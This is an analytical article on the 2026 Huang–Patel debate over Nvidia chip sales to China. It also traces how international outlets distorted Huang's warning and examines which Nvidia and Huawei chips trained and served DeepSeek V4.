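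The policy conclusion also depends on two assumptions that Huang mostly took for granted. One is that Chinese developers would stay on CUDA if Washington let them buy Nvidia's chips. The other is that keeping them on CUDA is worth more to the United States than the extra computing power is worth to China.

### Whether the controls push Chinese developers to Huawei

As evidence, Huang asked Patel to acknowledge that Huawei had just had a record year, that several Chinese chip companies had gone public, and that Nvidia had lost its once very large share of the Chinese market. Patel agreed about the first two. But he thought Huang couldn't consistently claim both that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are far better and that China would do the same things without them.

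"In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," Huang replied. That is consistent as a description of what customers do, since a lab can prefer Nvidia's chips and still get by on Huawei's. But it doesn't settle what Nvidia's chips would do for Chinese AI. Patel pointed out that a better chip means more computing power, which means a better model. Huang first said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, then conceded the point: "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

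The economics blogger Noah Smith finds Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power incoherent. In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026), he asks why AI companies pay so much for Nvidia's chips if they could do as well by wiring together cheap, older ones. He also notes that Huang explained the cleverness of Chinese algorithms by saying that researchers there are "limited in compute", which Patel had been trying to get him to admit.

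Several of Huang's supporting facts were also weaker than they sounded. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects responses to the interview alongside his own. Mowshowitz disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares. He quotes Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, who objected to the figure of 60% for mainstream chips. The figure counts a washing machine's controller the same as an H200, but what matters for AI is the number of operations per second. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford called the remark about Mythos "just plainly false". He said that Anthropic had trained a model of roughly 10 trillion weights on Amazon's Trainium chips, and that China has nothing as capable.

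Huang's point about energy may weaken his argument. He said China has data centres "sitting completely empty, fully powered", so it can make up for slow chips by using four or ten times as many. But if China has plenty of power and few chips, it can use every chip Nvidia sells it immediately. In the United States, where Huang said energy was the limit, an extra chip may have to wait for a power connection. Several people Mowshowitz quotes made this objection, and one saw it as a reason to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment as well.

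Huang's account has a large gap concerning that equipment. Smith separates the controls on AI chips, which were the subject of the interview, from those on chipmaking machines, which hardly anyone in Washington disputes. He thinks there is a debate about chip sales only because the equipment controls have succeeded. If SMIC could make enough good accelerators, China would hardly need Nvidia's. The equipment controls thus work against the outcome Huang fears, because they limit what Huawei can sell in place of Nvidia's chips.

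American policy is also not the only thing pushing Chinese developers towards Huawei. Beijing warned companies off the H20 in 2025 and was blocking the H200 when Huang spoke. Mowshowitz expects the Chinese government to block Nvidia's sales whenever they threaten Huawei's. Huang is right that Chinese labs are turning to Huawei, as DeepSeek was when he spoke, but he did not show that Washington could stop this by allowing more sales.

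### How closely a model is tied to one stack

Patel's main objection to the DeepSeek remark was that American labs already move between chips. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. "I am the evidence," Huang told Patel, meaning that developers create AI models on Nvidia's stack and that the models run best there. Developers tune their models for the chips they have, so this is weak evidence of how well the same models would run on other chips after as much tuning. Anthropic's use of all three kinds of chip suggests that a rich lab can get good results on each.

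Huang's better reply was that most buyers are not Anthropic. He said that switching takes a lot of work, and that a customer in the Middle East or the "global south" will judge a model by how it runs "out of the box". Mowshowitz answers that somebody only has to do the work once. If the weights are open, anyone can publish a version tuned for Nvidia's chips, and AI tools are making that easier. Nvidia has more reason than anyone to do it. When Patel said he trusted Nvidia's engineers to manage, Huang objected that AI is "more than kernel optimization", but then said, "We're going to do our best."

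How much difference tuning makes can be estimated from figures in the interview. Huang said that Nvidia's engineers, when they work on an AI lab's software, commonly make a model run 1.5, two or three times as fast. Patel put the 910C at a third to a half of the H200, depending on the measure. The two effects are therefore about the same size. Let *P* be a chip's speed on a well-tuned model, *C* its price and *t* the share of that speed that a particular model reaches. A buyer who wants the most speed for the money chooses Huawei's chip (*H*) over Nvidia's (*N*) when

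$$\frac{t_H P_H}{C_H} > \frac{t_N P_N}{C_N}$$

Suppose Nvidia's chip is 2.5 times as fast as Huawei's and costs the same. If a new model runs at full speed on Huawei's chip but at only 40% of full speed on Nvidia's, both chips run it equally fast, and a small discount would make Huawei's the better buy. Once engineers get the model running at 80% of full speed on Nvidia's chip, that chip runs it twice as fast as Huawei's for the same price.

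An advantage in tuning can therefore outweigh better hardware, but only while it lasts. V4's hundredfold speed-up on AMD's accelerators is an extreme case. A single launch would not be enough for Huang's prediction to come true. New models would have to keep arriving on Huawei's chips first, so that Nvidia was always catching up, or developers would have to build them around something that only Huawei's hardware does well. Either is possible.

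### Whether buyers abroad would choose Huawei

Patel did not dispute that Chinese open models spread. Huang called China the largest contributor to open-source software and open models. He added that "today" this work was built on Nvidia's stack, so in April 2026 he still saw the danger as a future one.

However, Huang went from talking about some models to talking about all of them when he warned Patel about a world in which "all of the AI models run best on somebody else's tech stack". Mowshowitz objects that the most important models, and probably the best ones, would not be among those tuned for Chinese hardware. The provider chooses the chip for people who use Claude or GPT over the internet. Huang's argument applies to organisations that run open models on hardware they buy or rent, and its strength depends on how much of the world's AI use they come to account for.

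Patel objected in most detail to the idea that such buyers would choose Huawei. In a few years Nvidia's chips will be on a 1.6-nanometre process, and he expected China's to still be at 7 nanometres. For buyers to choose Huawei, Chinese developers would have to tune their models so closely to the older chips that the models ran better on them than on Nvidia's newest.

Huang replied that the manufacturing process matters much less than people think. He said Blackwell is 50 times as good as Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, but that better transistors improved performance by only about 75% over three years. On those figures, design and software contributed the remaining factor of almost 29 (50 ÷ 1.75). Earlier in the interview he had described the fifty-fold gain as a gain in energy efficiency, and Mowshowitz points out that it does not compare individual chips. By the specifications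 in the table above, a B200 has 2.3 times the FP8 speed of an H200 and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth. The larger gain comes from whole systems running models that suit them.

Huang's general point is right, and it explains why Huawei works so hard on supernodes, but it doesn't adequately answer Patel. If design and software account for most of the gain, Huawei has to match Nvidia in those too, and Huang had spent the previous hour explaining why nobody can. He also told Patel that China could use twice as many chips because its energy is practically free. This helps Huawei at home, but customers in countries with expensive electricity would have to pay for the extra power. Huawei would also need enough chips left to export after supplying its own market.

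### Whether sales would keep China on CUDA

Patel asked how selling chips now would help the United States later, when Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China for years and Chinese brands now dominate both markets. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He said a driver can change brands overnight, but people who change computing platforms have to redo their software. He pointed to x86, the processor design used in most PCs and servers, and Arm, the one used in phones, both of which have kept their users for decades. He dismissed the idea that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market anyway as a "loser premise".

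x86 and Arm are better comparisons than cars, because with chips too the cost of leaving is mostly the cost of rewriting software. They don't show that nobody leaves. Apple moved its Mac computers from x86 to Arm chips of its own design, starting in 2020, and it did so because it could pay for the work and wanted control. The same may be true of China's largest AI companies, which also have a government urging them on. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'nearly lost his composure'* raises the possibility that Beijing will simply order them to change over once Chinese chips are good enough.

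Wildeford thought the difficulty of switching from CUDA was Huang's strongest point, but that it weakened his case. In the response Mowshowitz quotes, Wildeford argued that if developers worldwide are already tied to CUDA, sales to China do little to tie them more closely and just give Chinese companies better hardware to use while they build a replacement. Huang would probably answer that developers become less tied to CUDA when they stop using it. He told Patel that the controls had already forced China's AI developers to concentrate on Chinese designs, though it was "not too late" to win them back.

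Huang drew a parallel with telecommunications. He said policies like those Patel was defending had driven American telecoms companies out of most of the world, "to the point where we don't control our own telecommunications anymore". At CSIS he had used Huawei's rise in 5G to show what a protected home market can do. This time he blamed American policy, without saying which one. The history doesn't fit export controls very well, because Lucent, the leading American maker of telephone equipment, merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, more than a decade before Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. Mowshowitz also rejects the parallel. It does support the more modest point that an industry which loses its place in the world market may not get it back.

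### What the chips would do for China

The interview was most heated over the risks of selling chips. Patel argued that any extra computing power helps a rival because it lets a lab train a better model and run more copies of it, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He also argued that timing matters. Anthropic reached Mythos first, so it could hold the model back while American companies repaired their software. Huang accused Patel of going to extremes and asked him to acknowledge, in turn, that "any marginal sales" by American technology companies are beneficial, which Patel declined to do.

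Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, as Patel's estimate implies, and Nvidia has another 10 to sell. The American lead grows to 11 to 1 if American companies buy them and shrinks to 5 to 1 if Chinese companies do. Huang said at one point that the United States had a hundred times as much computing power as anywhere else, but this makes his case harder to defend. If China had only 1 unit, the lead would be 110 to 1 if American companies bought the chips and about 9 to 1 if Chinese companies did.

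The calculation assumes that each chip sold to China is one that an American buyer goes without. Huang accepted this when he agreed with Patel that GPUs are in short supply. The point is central to Mowshowitz's critique. He argues that as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, exporting to China wins no new market for the United States and only changes where the chips go. If the shortage ended, sales to China would no longer deprive American buyers of chips, but they would still strengthen Chinese labs.

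Patel quoted Amodei, who had likened chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang called it "lunacy" to compare AI with such things. Patel also compared computing power with enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses but which nobody ships to rivals. Huang called this "a lousy analogy", since a chip is something "they can make themselves". He added that Patel's logic would also justify restricting memory chips or electricity. Patel answered that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory.

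As safeguards, Huang proposed that the United States stay ahead and talk to China about how people use AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls his faith in dialogue "willfully naïve". Its *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* cites Barack Obama's attempt to get Xi Jinping to limit hacking, which produced a truce of perhaps three months. Mowshowitz adds that, because open models can be downloaded by anyone, North Korea could get the same weights even if Beijing kept its word.

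The danger from hacking may be smaller than Patel suggested. ChinaTalk agrees with him about computing power but doubts that a lead in cyberattacks lasts long. Once defenders know what such a model can do, they can disconnect critical systems from the internet and harden their communications. A country also still needs large quantities of ordinary weapons to fight a war. This weakens the argument from Mythos but not the more general one, since armed forces also use AI for targeting and logistics.

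Patel and Huang never agreed on what winning would mean, because Patel cared most about who has the most capable model and Huang about whose hardware everyone uses. Patel asked what good it would do if a Chinese company used Nvidia's hardware to build the next Mythos first and find the holes in American software. "It's not good," Huang replied. "So let's not let it happen." But a moment earlier he had said that an AI model which "runs best on the American tech stack" was good news, without asking whose model it was.

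### Nvidia's interest and the case for Huang's view

Many early commentators attributed the gap to money. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on its inventory when Washington stopped sales of the H20 in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that May. A later Fortune article (2025) reported that by October Huang was saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and that he couldn't imagine any policymaker wanting that result. Data centres bring in about 90% of the company's revenue, which was $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to O'Byrne's *But China?* (2026). In *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, the security specialist Daniel Miessler (2026) accepted Huang's point about keeping a rival dependent on American technology, but thought that Huang's pay kept him from hearing Patel's point.

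The shortage of GPUs complicates this explanation. Nvidia gains little for now from selling chips in China if it can sell all of them elsewhere. Its larger interest is in the future, when supply may catch up with demand and a strong Huawei would compete for the same customers. Huang says he fears that same future for the United States. His motive is a good reason to check his claims, several of which did not hold up, but it is not evidence for or against the mechanism he described.

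His motives came under closer scrutiny in November 2026, when Nvidia's board was investigating his conduct. According to the Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), his advocacy had until then been easy to explain as ordinary self-interest. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, but he was chief executive again eleven days later.

Other critics offered what they thought was a better argument for Huang's position. Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, wrote in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* (2026) that Huang's answers on China "fell flat". He thought the strongest argument was that the world's AI models are more likely to reflect American values if they are built on Nvidia's technology. He suspected that Huang could not say so because he feared Beijing's reaction. But it is hard to see how Nvidia's technology would have this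 effect, since a chip does the same arithmetic whatever the model's values, and DeepSeek trained R1, a thoroughly Chinese model, on Nvidia's hardware.

Mowshowitz credits David Sacks with a related argument, that if Nvidia's chips dominated the Chinese market, American models and applications would too, because they all form one stack. Mowshowitz rejects this with good reason, since Chinese companies used Nvidia's chips to build their own models while Nvidia still dominated that market.

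In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who became a White House adviser on AI, predicted that anyone who expects the leading labs to reach superhuman AI within a few years would side with Patel, and that most others would side with Huang. If the next few years are decisive, it makes sense to deny a rival computing power now and worry about standards later. If AI spreads slowly, like earlier technologies, the platform that most people build on may matter more. Mowshowitz thinks Huang is wrong either way, because computing power is valuable to an economy even without superhuman AI.

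ChinaTalk thought Patel won on substance but still advised readers to take Huang seriously. It quotes at length from teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator, who argues that people like Patel are trained to produce consistent arguments, while Huang is trained not to lose. On this view, Huang's judgement about which moves strengthen a company is worth more than his ability to defend that judgement in debate. That is a fair reason to listen to him about how developers become attached to a platform, since he has spent decades building that attachment, but a weaker reason to listen to him about cyberattacks or Chinese politics.

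The political scientist Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, opposes the American controls. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, written after Huang's return in November 2026, he argues that America is building "the very rival it fears" because its controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers. He adds that controls on computing power can't work unless Washington extends them to more and more of the digital economy. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (not the podcaster) and his colleagues support some restrictions in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests.

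Mueller cites the $47 billion fund for the chip industry that China launched in May 2024, and Beijing's efforts to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Both suggest that China would have tried to replace Nvidia whatever Washington did. But money alone doesn't give a chipmaker customers who report faults and write software for its products. Xu acknowledged in 2025 that the users DeepSeek brought to Ascend sent Huawei complaints and requests. If Chinese companies had been free to buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei might have had fewer such users, and its software might have improved more slowly.

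## How the warning was reported in different countries

News sites began reporting Huang's warning the day after the interview, mostly in short articles that left out much of the argument around it. Reporters also changed the remark, tying his hypothetical to V4 and to particular Huawei products. Several wrote that he predicted China itself would overtake the United States, though he had been talking about its standards and tech stack. Reports also differed on how bad he said the outcome would be, from "negative" in Pakistan to "disaster" in China.

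### How the hypothetical became V4

The earliest article to connect the remark with V4 appeared on 16 April on Dataconomy, an English-language technology site with a German publisher. *Nvidia CEO says DeepSeek V4 on Huawei Ascend chips* (Çıtak, 2026) reported a rumour that V4 would run entirely on Ascend chips and presented Huang as responding to it. According to the headline, Huang considered this "a big threat to US dominance". Huang did not say "V4" or "Ascend" in the interview. The article does not quote him and refers only to "a recent interview", so readers could not easily check what he had said.

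It was a reasonable guess that Huang had V4 in mind, but Çıtak gave the guess as Huang's own statement.

Çıtak also changed the warning, describing V4 as using only Chinese-made components. Huang had spoken of the day DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" and of a model "optimized for Huawei", and neither phrase rules out other chips. The Decoder's headline about The Information's report had already used the word "entirely", so Çıtak may have combined that story with the interview.

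Other sites made the same change. ProPakistani's *US AI Dominance in Danger From Huawei Powered AI* (20 April 2026) reports that Huang warned against DeepSeek launching its next model entirely on Huawei hardware. ChannelNews' *Huawei Powered AI Push Raises Concerns Over US Tech Influence*, an Australian article published before V4's release, reports the same warning. Both articles then say, in the same order, that the world's AI could move away from American technology, that V4 is coming soon, and that it may use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. One site probably rewrote the other's article, or both rewrote a third. ProPakistani added that V4 might still support Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in which case the launch would not be entirely on Huawei hardware.

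The difference between "first" and "entirely" matters. If a model comes out first on Huawei's chips, Nvidia's engineers can tune it for their own chips afterwards, and Huang and Patel argued about how well that would work. That question doesn't arise for a model that runs only on Huawei's chips, because anyone who wants to run it has to use Huawei's hardware. An open-weight model is unlikely to remain limited to Huawei's chips for long.

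The Next Web, a technology site founded in Amsterdam, added background on Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip and CANN software in its article of 18 April. It mostly kept this background separate from Huang's words, but exaggerated some of it. The Information's sources had said that DeepSeek rewrote parts of V4's underlying code, while The Next Web wrote that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting "its core code" and was breaking its dependence on CUDA.

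In Pakistan, Geo News' *NVIDIA's CEO Jensen Huang warns China is set to become superior* attributes background information to Huang, reporting that he told the podcast DeepSeek was planning to move from CUDA to CANN. This is the most misleading change in the coverage of V4, because it makes Nvidia's chief executive appear to have confirmed a story that relied on unnamed sources.

Geo News almost certainly worked from The Next Web's article or a close copy of it. Both call V4 a "multimodal foundation model", compare Huawei's chips with Nvidia's H100, say that export controls have helped Chinese technology, and mention an effort in Washington to put DeepSeek on the Entity List. Geo News' version is shorter and less exact. The Next Web wrote that the 910C has roughly 60% of the H100's inference performance, while Geo News applied the figure to "Huawei's processors" in general and left out inference.

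The Next Web quoted Huang as saying that China has "abundant energy" and a "large pool of AI researchers". Geo News quoted him as saying that it has an "abundant supply of energy" and "a large number of AI experts". The closest phrases in the transcript are "an abundance of energy" and "army of AI researchers". Geo News seems to have reworded The Next Web's article, including the quotations, to avoid copying it.

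### How China's stack became China

Near the end of the interview, Huang said that if the United States gave up the Chinese market, China's standards and tech stack would "become superior to ours" as AI spread abroad.

By 17 April, the subject of the prediction had changed. *Nvidia CEO Warns Huawei-Optimised DeepSeek AI Would Be 'Horrible' for US* (OnPageNews, 2026) reports Huang as arguing that the spread of Chinese standards could let China surpass the United States in AI. OnPageNews condenses other outlets' stories, so the change probably came from a report published on 16 or 17 April. The Next Web may have used the same report, since it describes the danger in very similar terms, as DeepSeek optimising its models for Huawei's chips rather than American technology.

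The Next Web built its version from pieces of what Huang had said. It quoted him as saying "If future AI models are optimised in a very different way", but the transcript has "so that" instead of "If". It then wrote that China "will become superior to" the United States. Huang used those four words, but not about China. Geo News joined the pieces into one continuous quotation, ending "China will become superior to the U.S." It dropped the "if" from its headline, writing that China "is set to become superior".

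Geo News' version of the quotation replaced "so that" with "If", which removed the cause Huang had named. In the original, the trouble starts with an American decision to give up the Chinese market, and open models then spread its effects abroad. Geo News' version starts with the models and leaves out the American decision. Huang was criticising a policy, but a reader of the altered quotation would think he was only making a forecast about China.

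The change from "their tech stack" to "China" makes the prediction much broader. Huang described AI to Patel as a "five-layer cake", with energy at the bottom and applications, the layer he thought mattered most, at the top. He wanted the United States to win at every layer and complained that it was giving up the chip layer in China. American companies might keep making the most capable models while much of the world ran weaker, open ones on Huawei's hardware. That outcome would fit Huang's prediction but not the broader one Geo News printed.

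### From "horrible outcome" to "disaster"

OnPageNews, The Next Web and Geo News kept the phrase "horrible outcome". ProPakistani changed it to "negative outcome" and ChannelNews to "damaging outcome". The latter two articles are otherwise very similar, so the milder adjectives may just be the result of rewriting.

In Taiwan, EBC News gave two versions of Huang's warning in its report on V4's release. The first, 可怕的結果 ("terrible result"), is a close translation. The second, 令人擔憂的局面 ("a worrying situation"), is attributed to Huang as a description of mainstream models running on Huawei's chips first. It may be a loose version of another answer, in which Huang said it would be "bad news for us" if the world's AI models ran best on non-American hardware. EBC News also included Huang's remark that DeepSeek is "not an inconsequential advance", which the short English items left out.

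EBC News translated the ambiguous "first" as 優先, which suggests priority more than order in time. In this reading, developers put Huawei's chips ahead of others, which is close to what Huang told Patel when asked to explain.

The strongest wording came the day after V4's release. On 25 April, 网易科技, the technology channel of the Chinese internet company NetEase, published *DeepSeek V4发布戳中海外！黄仁勋预言的“灾难”降临* (2026). The headline literally means "DeepSeek V4's release hits home overseas! The 'disaster' Jensen Huang prophesied has arrived". 灾难 can also be translated as "catastrophe", so the remark could come back into English as a prediction of catastrophe, a word Huang did not use. EBC News used the ordinary Chinese for "horrible outcome".

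In South Korea, Financial News made a similar claim in its headline, also on 25 April: *Jensen Huang's 'Worst-Case' Scenario Becomes Reality, Raising Variables for K-Semiconductor* (2026). The article took its account of the launch partly from MyDrivers, a Chinese technology site, and discussed what V4 might mean for Korean chipmakers. SK Hynix and Samsung have a direct stake in Nvidia's sales because they make high-bandwidth memory for its chips.

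NetEase and Financial News both put the strong word in quotation marks, perhaps to label Huang's prediction rather than quote him exactly. Of the outlets in the table below, only NetEase uses a word that means disaster or catastrophe.

| Outlet | Date in April 2026 | What Huang warns about in this version | What he calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, Patel (US) | 15 | DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" | "horrible outcome" |
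| Dataconomy, Çıtak (Germany) | 16 | V4 runs entirely on Ascend chips | a big threat |
| OnPageNews | 17 | DeepSeek optimises future models for Huawei's chips | "horrible outcome" |
| The Next Web (Netherlands) | 18 | DeepSeek optimises its new models for Huawei's chips | "a horrible outcome" |
| ProPakistani (Pakistan) | 20 | DeepSeek launches its next model entirely on Huawei hardware | a negative outcome |
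| ChannelNews (Australia) | Before V4's release | DeepSeek's next model runs entirely on Huawei processors | a damaging outcome |
| Geo News (Pakistan) | Before V4's release | DeepSeek moves from CUDA to CANN | "horrible outcome" |
| EBC News (Taiwan) | On or after 24 | Mainstream models run on Huawei's chips first | 可怕的結果 (terrible result); 令人擔憂的局面 (worrying situation) |
| Financial News (South Korea) | 25 | V4 appears on Huawei's platform | "worst-case" scenario |
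| NetEase (China) | 25 | DeepSeek releases V4 | 灾难 (disaster) |

NetEase and Financial News changed the meaning of the warning mainly by announcing that what Huang warned about had happened, and less by their choice of noun. The Next Web had prepared the way a week earlier by calling V4 "the first major test" of the warning. It wrote that if V4 ran competitively on Huawei's chips, Huang's remark would look like "the most consequential forecast in the AI chip war so far". That test is easier to pass than Huang's, because he feared models that run best on Huawei's hardware and put American chips at a disadvantage. A model that runs well on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips would pass The Next Web's test without doing Nvidia any of the harm Huang described.

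The remark was also useful to NetEase as praise. When the head of the world's leading AI chip company says he dreads a Chinese product, he in effect vouches for it, and Chinese readers may find that more convincing than Huawei's claims about itself. In the United States, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices and with ‘full support’* (Gordon, 2026), published in Fortune on the day of the release, led with V4's low prices and Huawei's backing. Its headline presents Huawei's support as a feature of the product and doesn't mention Huang or a threat.

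### What the outlets chose as the news

Most outlets outside the United States led with the warning about chips, while some American writers focused more on the quarrel. Kantrowitz wrote on 17 April that Huang, usually a "master of media", had lost his calm, and Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that he "nearly lost his composure".

Kantrowitz called the line "I didn't wake up a loser" an instant classic. Huang actually said, "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser." This misquotation is harmless, since it keeps the meaning and is easier to remember.

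The transcript partly supports the accounts of a quarrel, though it can't show how angry anyone sounded. Huang called the extremes in Patel's argument "childish" and accused him of defending a "ridiculous" claim. But when Patel offered to change the subject, Huang answered, "You don't have to move on. I'm enjoying it." At the end, both men said they had enjoyed the conversation.

None of these outlets led with Huang's call for dialogue with China, although he made it twice and told Patel that contact between the two countries' researchers was "glaringly missing". The call was hard to fit into a headline about a Chinese threat, and it may have seemed less newsworthy than a rare admission of worry from Nvidia.

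The coverage also omitted Huang's case for selling chips to China. Çıtak mentions neither export controls nor Nvidia's wish to sell there. The Next Web argues that the controls are speeding up the development of a Chinese alternative, but it presents this as its own analysis. Huang had made the same point to Patel, saying that forcing Nvidia out of China had "accelerated their chip industry". Without that part of the interview, readers could easily mistake his warning for an argument for tighter controls on China, when he was arguing for looser ones.

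## The release of V4 on 24 April 2026 and the hardware behind it

On Friday 24 April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two versions, Pro and the smaller, cheaper Flash. DeepSeek (2026) said in its English announcement that both were available the same day on its website and through its API, which lets other software send requests to the models. The weights were open, under a licence that allows commercial use. Because V4 was a preview, DeepSeek could still change the models before a final version, for which it gave no date.

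| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Weights used for each token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Longest context (tokens) | 1 million | 1 million |
| Launch price per million tokens of output | $3.48 | $0.28 |

OpenAI and Anthropic charged $30 and $25 for the same amount of output, Fortune (2026) reported.

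The context is the text a model can take into account at once, including the prompt and what it has written so far. A million tokens is enough for several long novels. Relating each new token to a million earlier ones would take a lot of computation, so DeepSeek used two shortcuts in alternating layers. In the first, the model merges every four tokens into a single entry and selects the 1,024 most relevant entries. In the second, it merges every 128 tokens and uses all the entries. At the end of a million-token text, the first method selects from 250,000 entries and the second uses about 7,800. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company puts the memory needed for earlier tokens at a tenth of what V3.2 needed. These operations were new, so every chipmaker needed new kernels before V4 could run well on its hardware.

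DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro in its strongest mode was slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning benchmarks, and estimated that the model trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". On agent tasks, where a model carries out work in several steps, DeepSeek rated V4 Pro level with the best open models and slightly behind the best closed ones.

The estimate probably overstates V4's standing, because DeepSeek was comparing V4 with models that their makers had already improved on. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 hours before, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 Release*, and Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview.

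DeepSeek updated Flash in July and Pro in August, again with open weights, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). By October, it had also released a V4.1 version of Flash.

### The chips that trained V4

The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that on launch day DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had used to train V4. DeepSeek's English announcement doesn't mention chips.

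Several passages in the technical report suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia GPUs. DeepSeek writes that it built V4's training framework on the one for V3, a model it had trained on Nvidia H800s. The description of the backward pass, which happens only in training, is stronger evidence. The order in which a computer adds rounded numbers can change the total slightly, so DeepSeek gave each "SM" its own buffer and then combined the results in a fixed order. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the groups of arithmetic units in its GPUs. DeepSeek also checked that its kernels could match handwritten CUDA code to the last bit.

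A lab that had trained mainly on Ascends would be unlikely to describe its training code in these terms. DeepSeek might still have used Ascends for some of the work, since a company can keep two versions of its code and describe only one.

Hours after the release, Huawei announced that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported. Another Reuters story from launch day, *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026), described this as "some of the V4's training process". That wording doesn't specify Flash, so readers might think Huawei's chips also helped train Pro.

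"Part" could mean that Huawei's chips handled a long stretch of pre-training, in which DeepSeek trained each model on trillions of tokens of text, or only some of the later steps. In the post-training that followed, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in one model.

There is an upper limit, however. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses:

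$$\text{Pro: } 6 \times 49\times10^{9} \times 33\times10^{12} \approx 9.7\times10^{24}$$

$$\text{Flash: } 6 \times 13\times10^{9} \times 32\times10^{12} \approx 2.5\times10^{24}$$

Even if Ascend chips had done all of Flash's pre-training, they would have done only about a fifth of the two models' combined pre-training.

Huawei's claim is plausible, because DeepSeek had reportedly kept training its smaller models on Ascends after the R2 failure. *国产化训练从 0 到 1 里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义* (王, 2026), a note to investors from the broker Soochow Securities, goes further and calls V4 a milestone for training on Chinese chips. According to a slide it reproduces from an AI forum, Ascends took part in training Flash while engineers were still adapting Pro's training to Chinese chips. Yet the note also credits V4 with a breakthrough in training a model of more than a trillion weights on such chips, and only Pro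 is that large. It ends by recommending shares in Chinese chip companies.

Two later reports suggest that full training on Ascends had not yet happened. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all of its weights (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was an achievement for the 910C, but the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

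In November, Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek planned to train its next model mainly on the Ascend 950. Li described this as a possible move from inference to full training, which would make little sense if DeepSeek had already fully trained V4 on Ascend chips. DeepSeek therefore probably trained most of V4 on Nvidia's chips, while Ascends did an unknown share of the work on Flash.

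### The chips DeepSeek tested V4 on

DeepSeek was more open about testing. It wrote in the technical report that it had validated one scheme on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend NPUs. The scheme speeds up mixture-of-experts layers by letting chips calculate while other tokens are still travelling between them.

The Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* emphasized this, noting that DeepSeek had never before put the two companies' chips in the same validation framework. The test shows that DeepSeek had Ascends and engineers who could program them well. But it covered only one method for one part of the model, and DeepSeek also ran it on Nvidia's chips, so it is weak evidence of a break from Nvidia.

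DeepSeek published only its CUDA code for the scheme, a kernel called MegaMoE. The Soochow note says this kernel already runs on Ascends, but DeepSeek wrote only that the scheme had run on them, possibly with a different kernel. The note also calls the kernel "MegaMoE2", but the 2 appears to be a footnote number that follows the name in DeepSeek's report.

On launch day, then, outside programmers could study and improve DeepSeek's own kernel for Nvidia's chips but had no equivalent for Huawei's and had to rely on the kernels that Huawei supplied. DeepSeek released Ascend support for its main kernel libraries more than five months later, on 30 September, according to a second SemiAnalysis article, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Dylan Patel, 2026). In December, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) that DeepSeek had also released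 the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascends.

### The chips that served users on the first day

Huawei's Ascend chips served part of DeepSeek's official API from the day V4 was released, according to Shan and colleagues, so some users that day may have received answers from an Ascend chip without knowing it.

Ascend chips probably handled only a small share of the computing, at least for Pro. DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting Pro's service, and that it expected relief once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes shipped in quantity in the second half of the year. Those supernodes could hardly have handled most of the computing before then, so Nvidia's GPUs, perhaps with some older Ascends, must have done so.

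The prices fit this explanation. Pro uses 3.8 times as many weights per token as Flash and has 5.6 times as many in total, but its output cost 12 times as much. Baptista reports that DeepSeek attributed the difference to the shortage. In October, Shan and Patel still did not expect DeepSeek to move mainly to Huawei's stack until 2027 or 2028.

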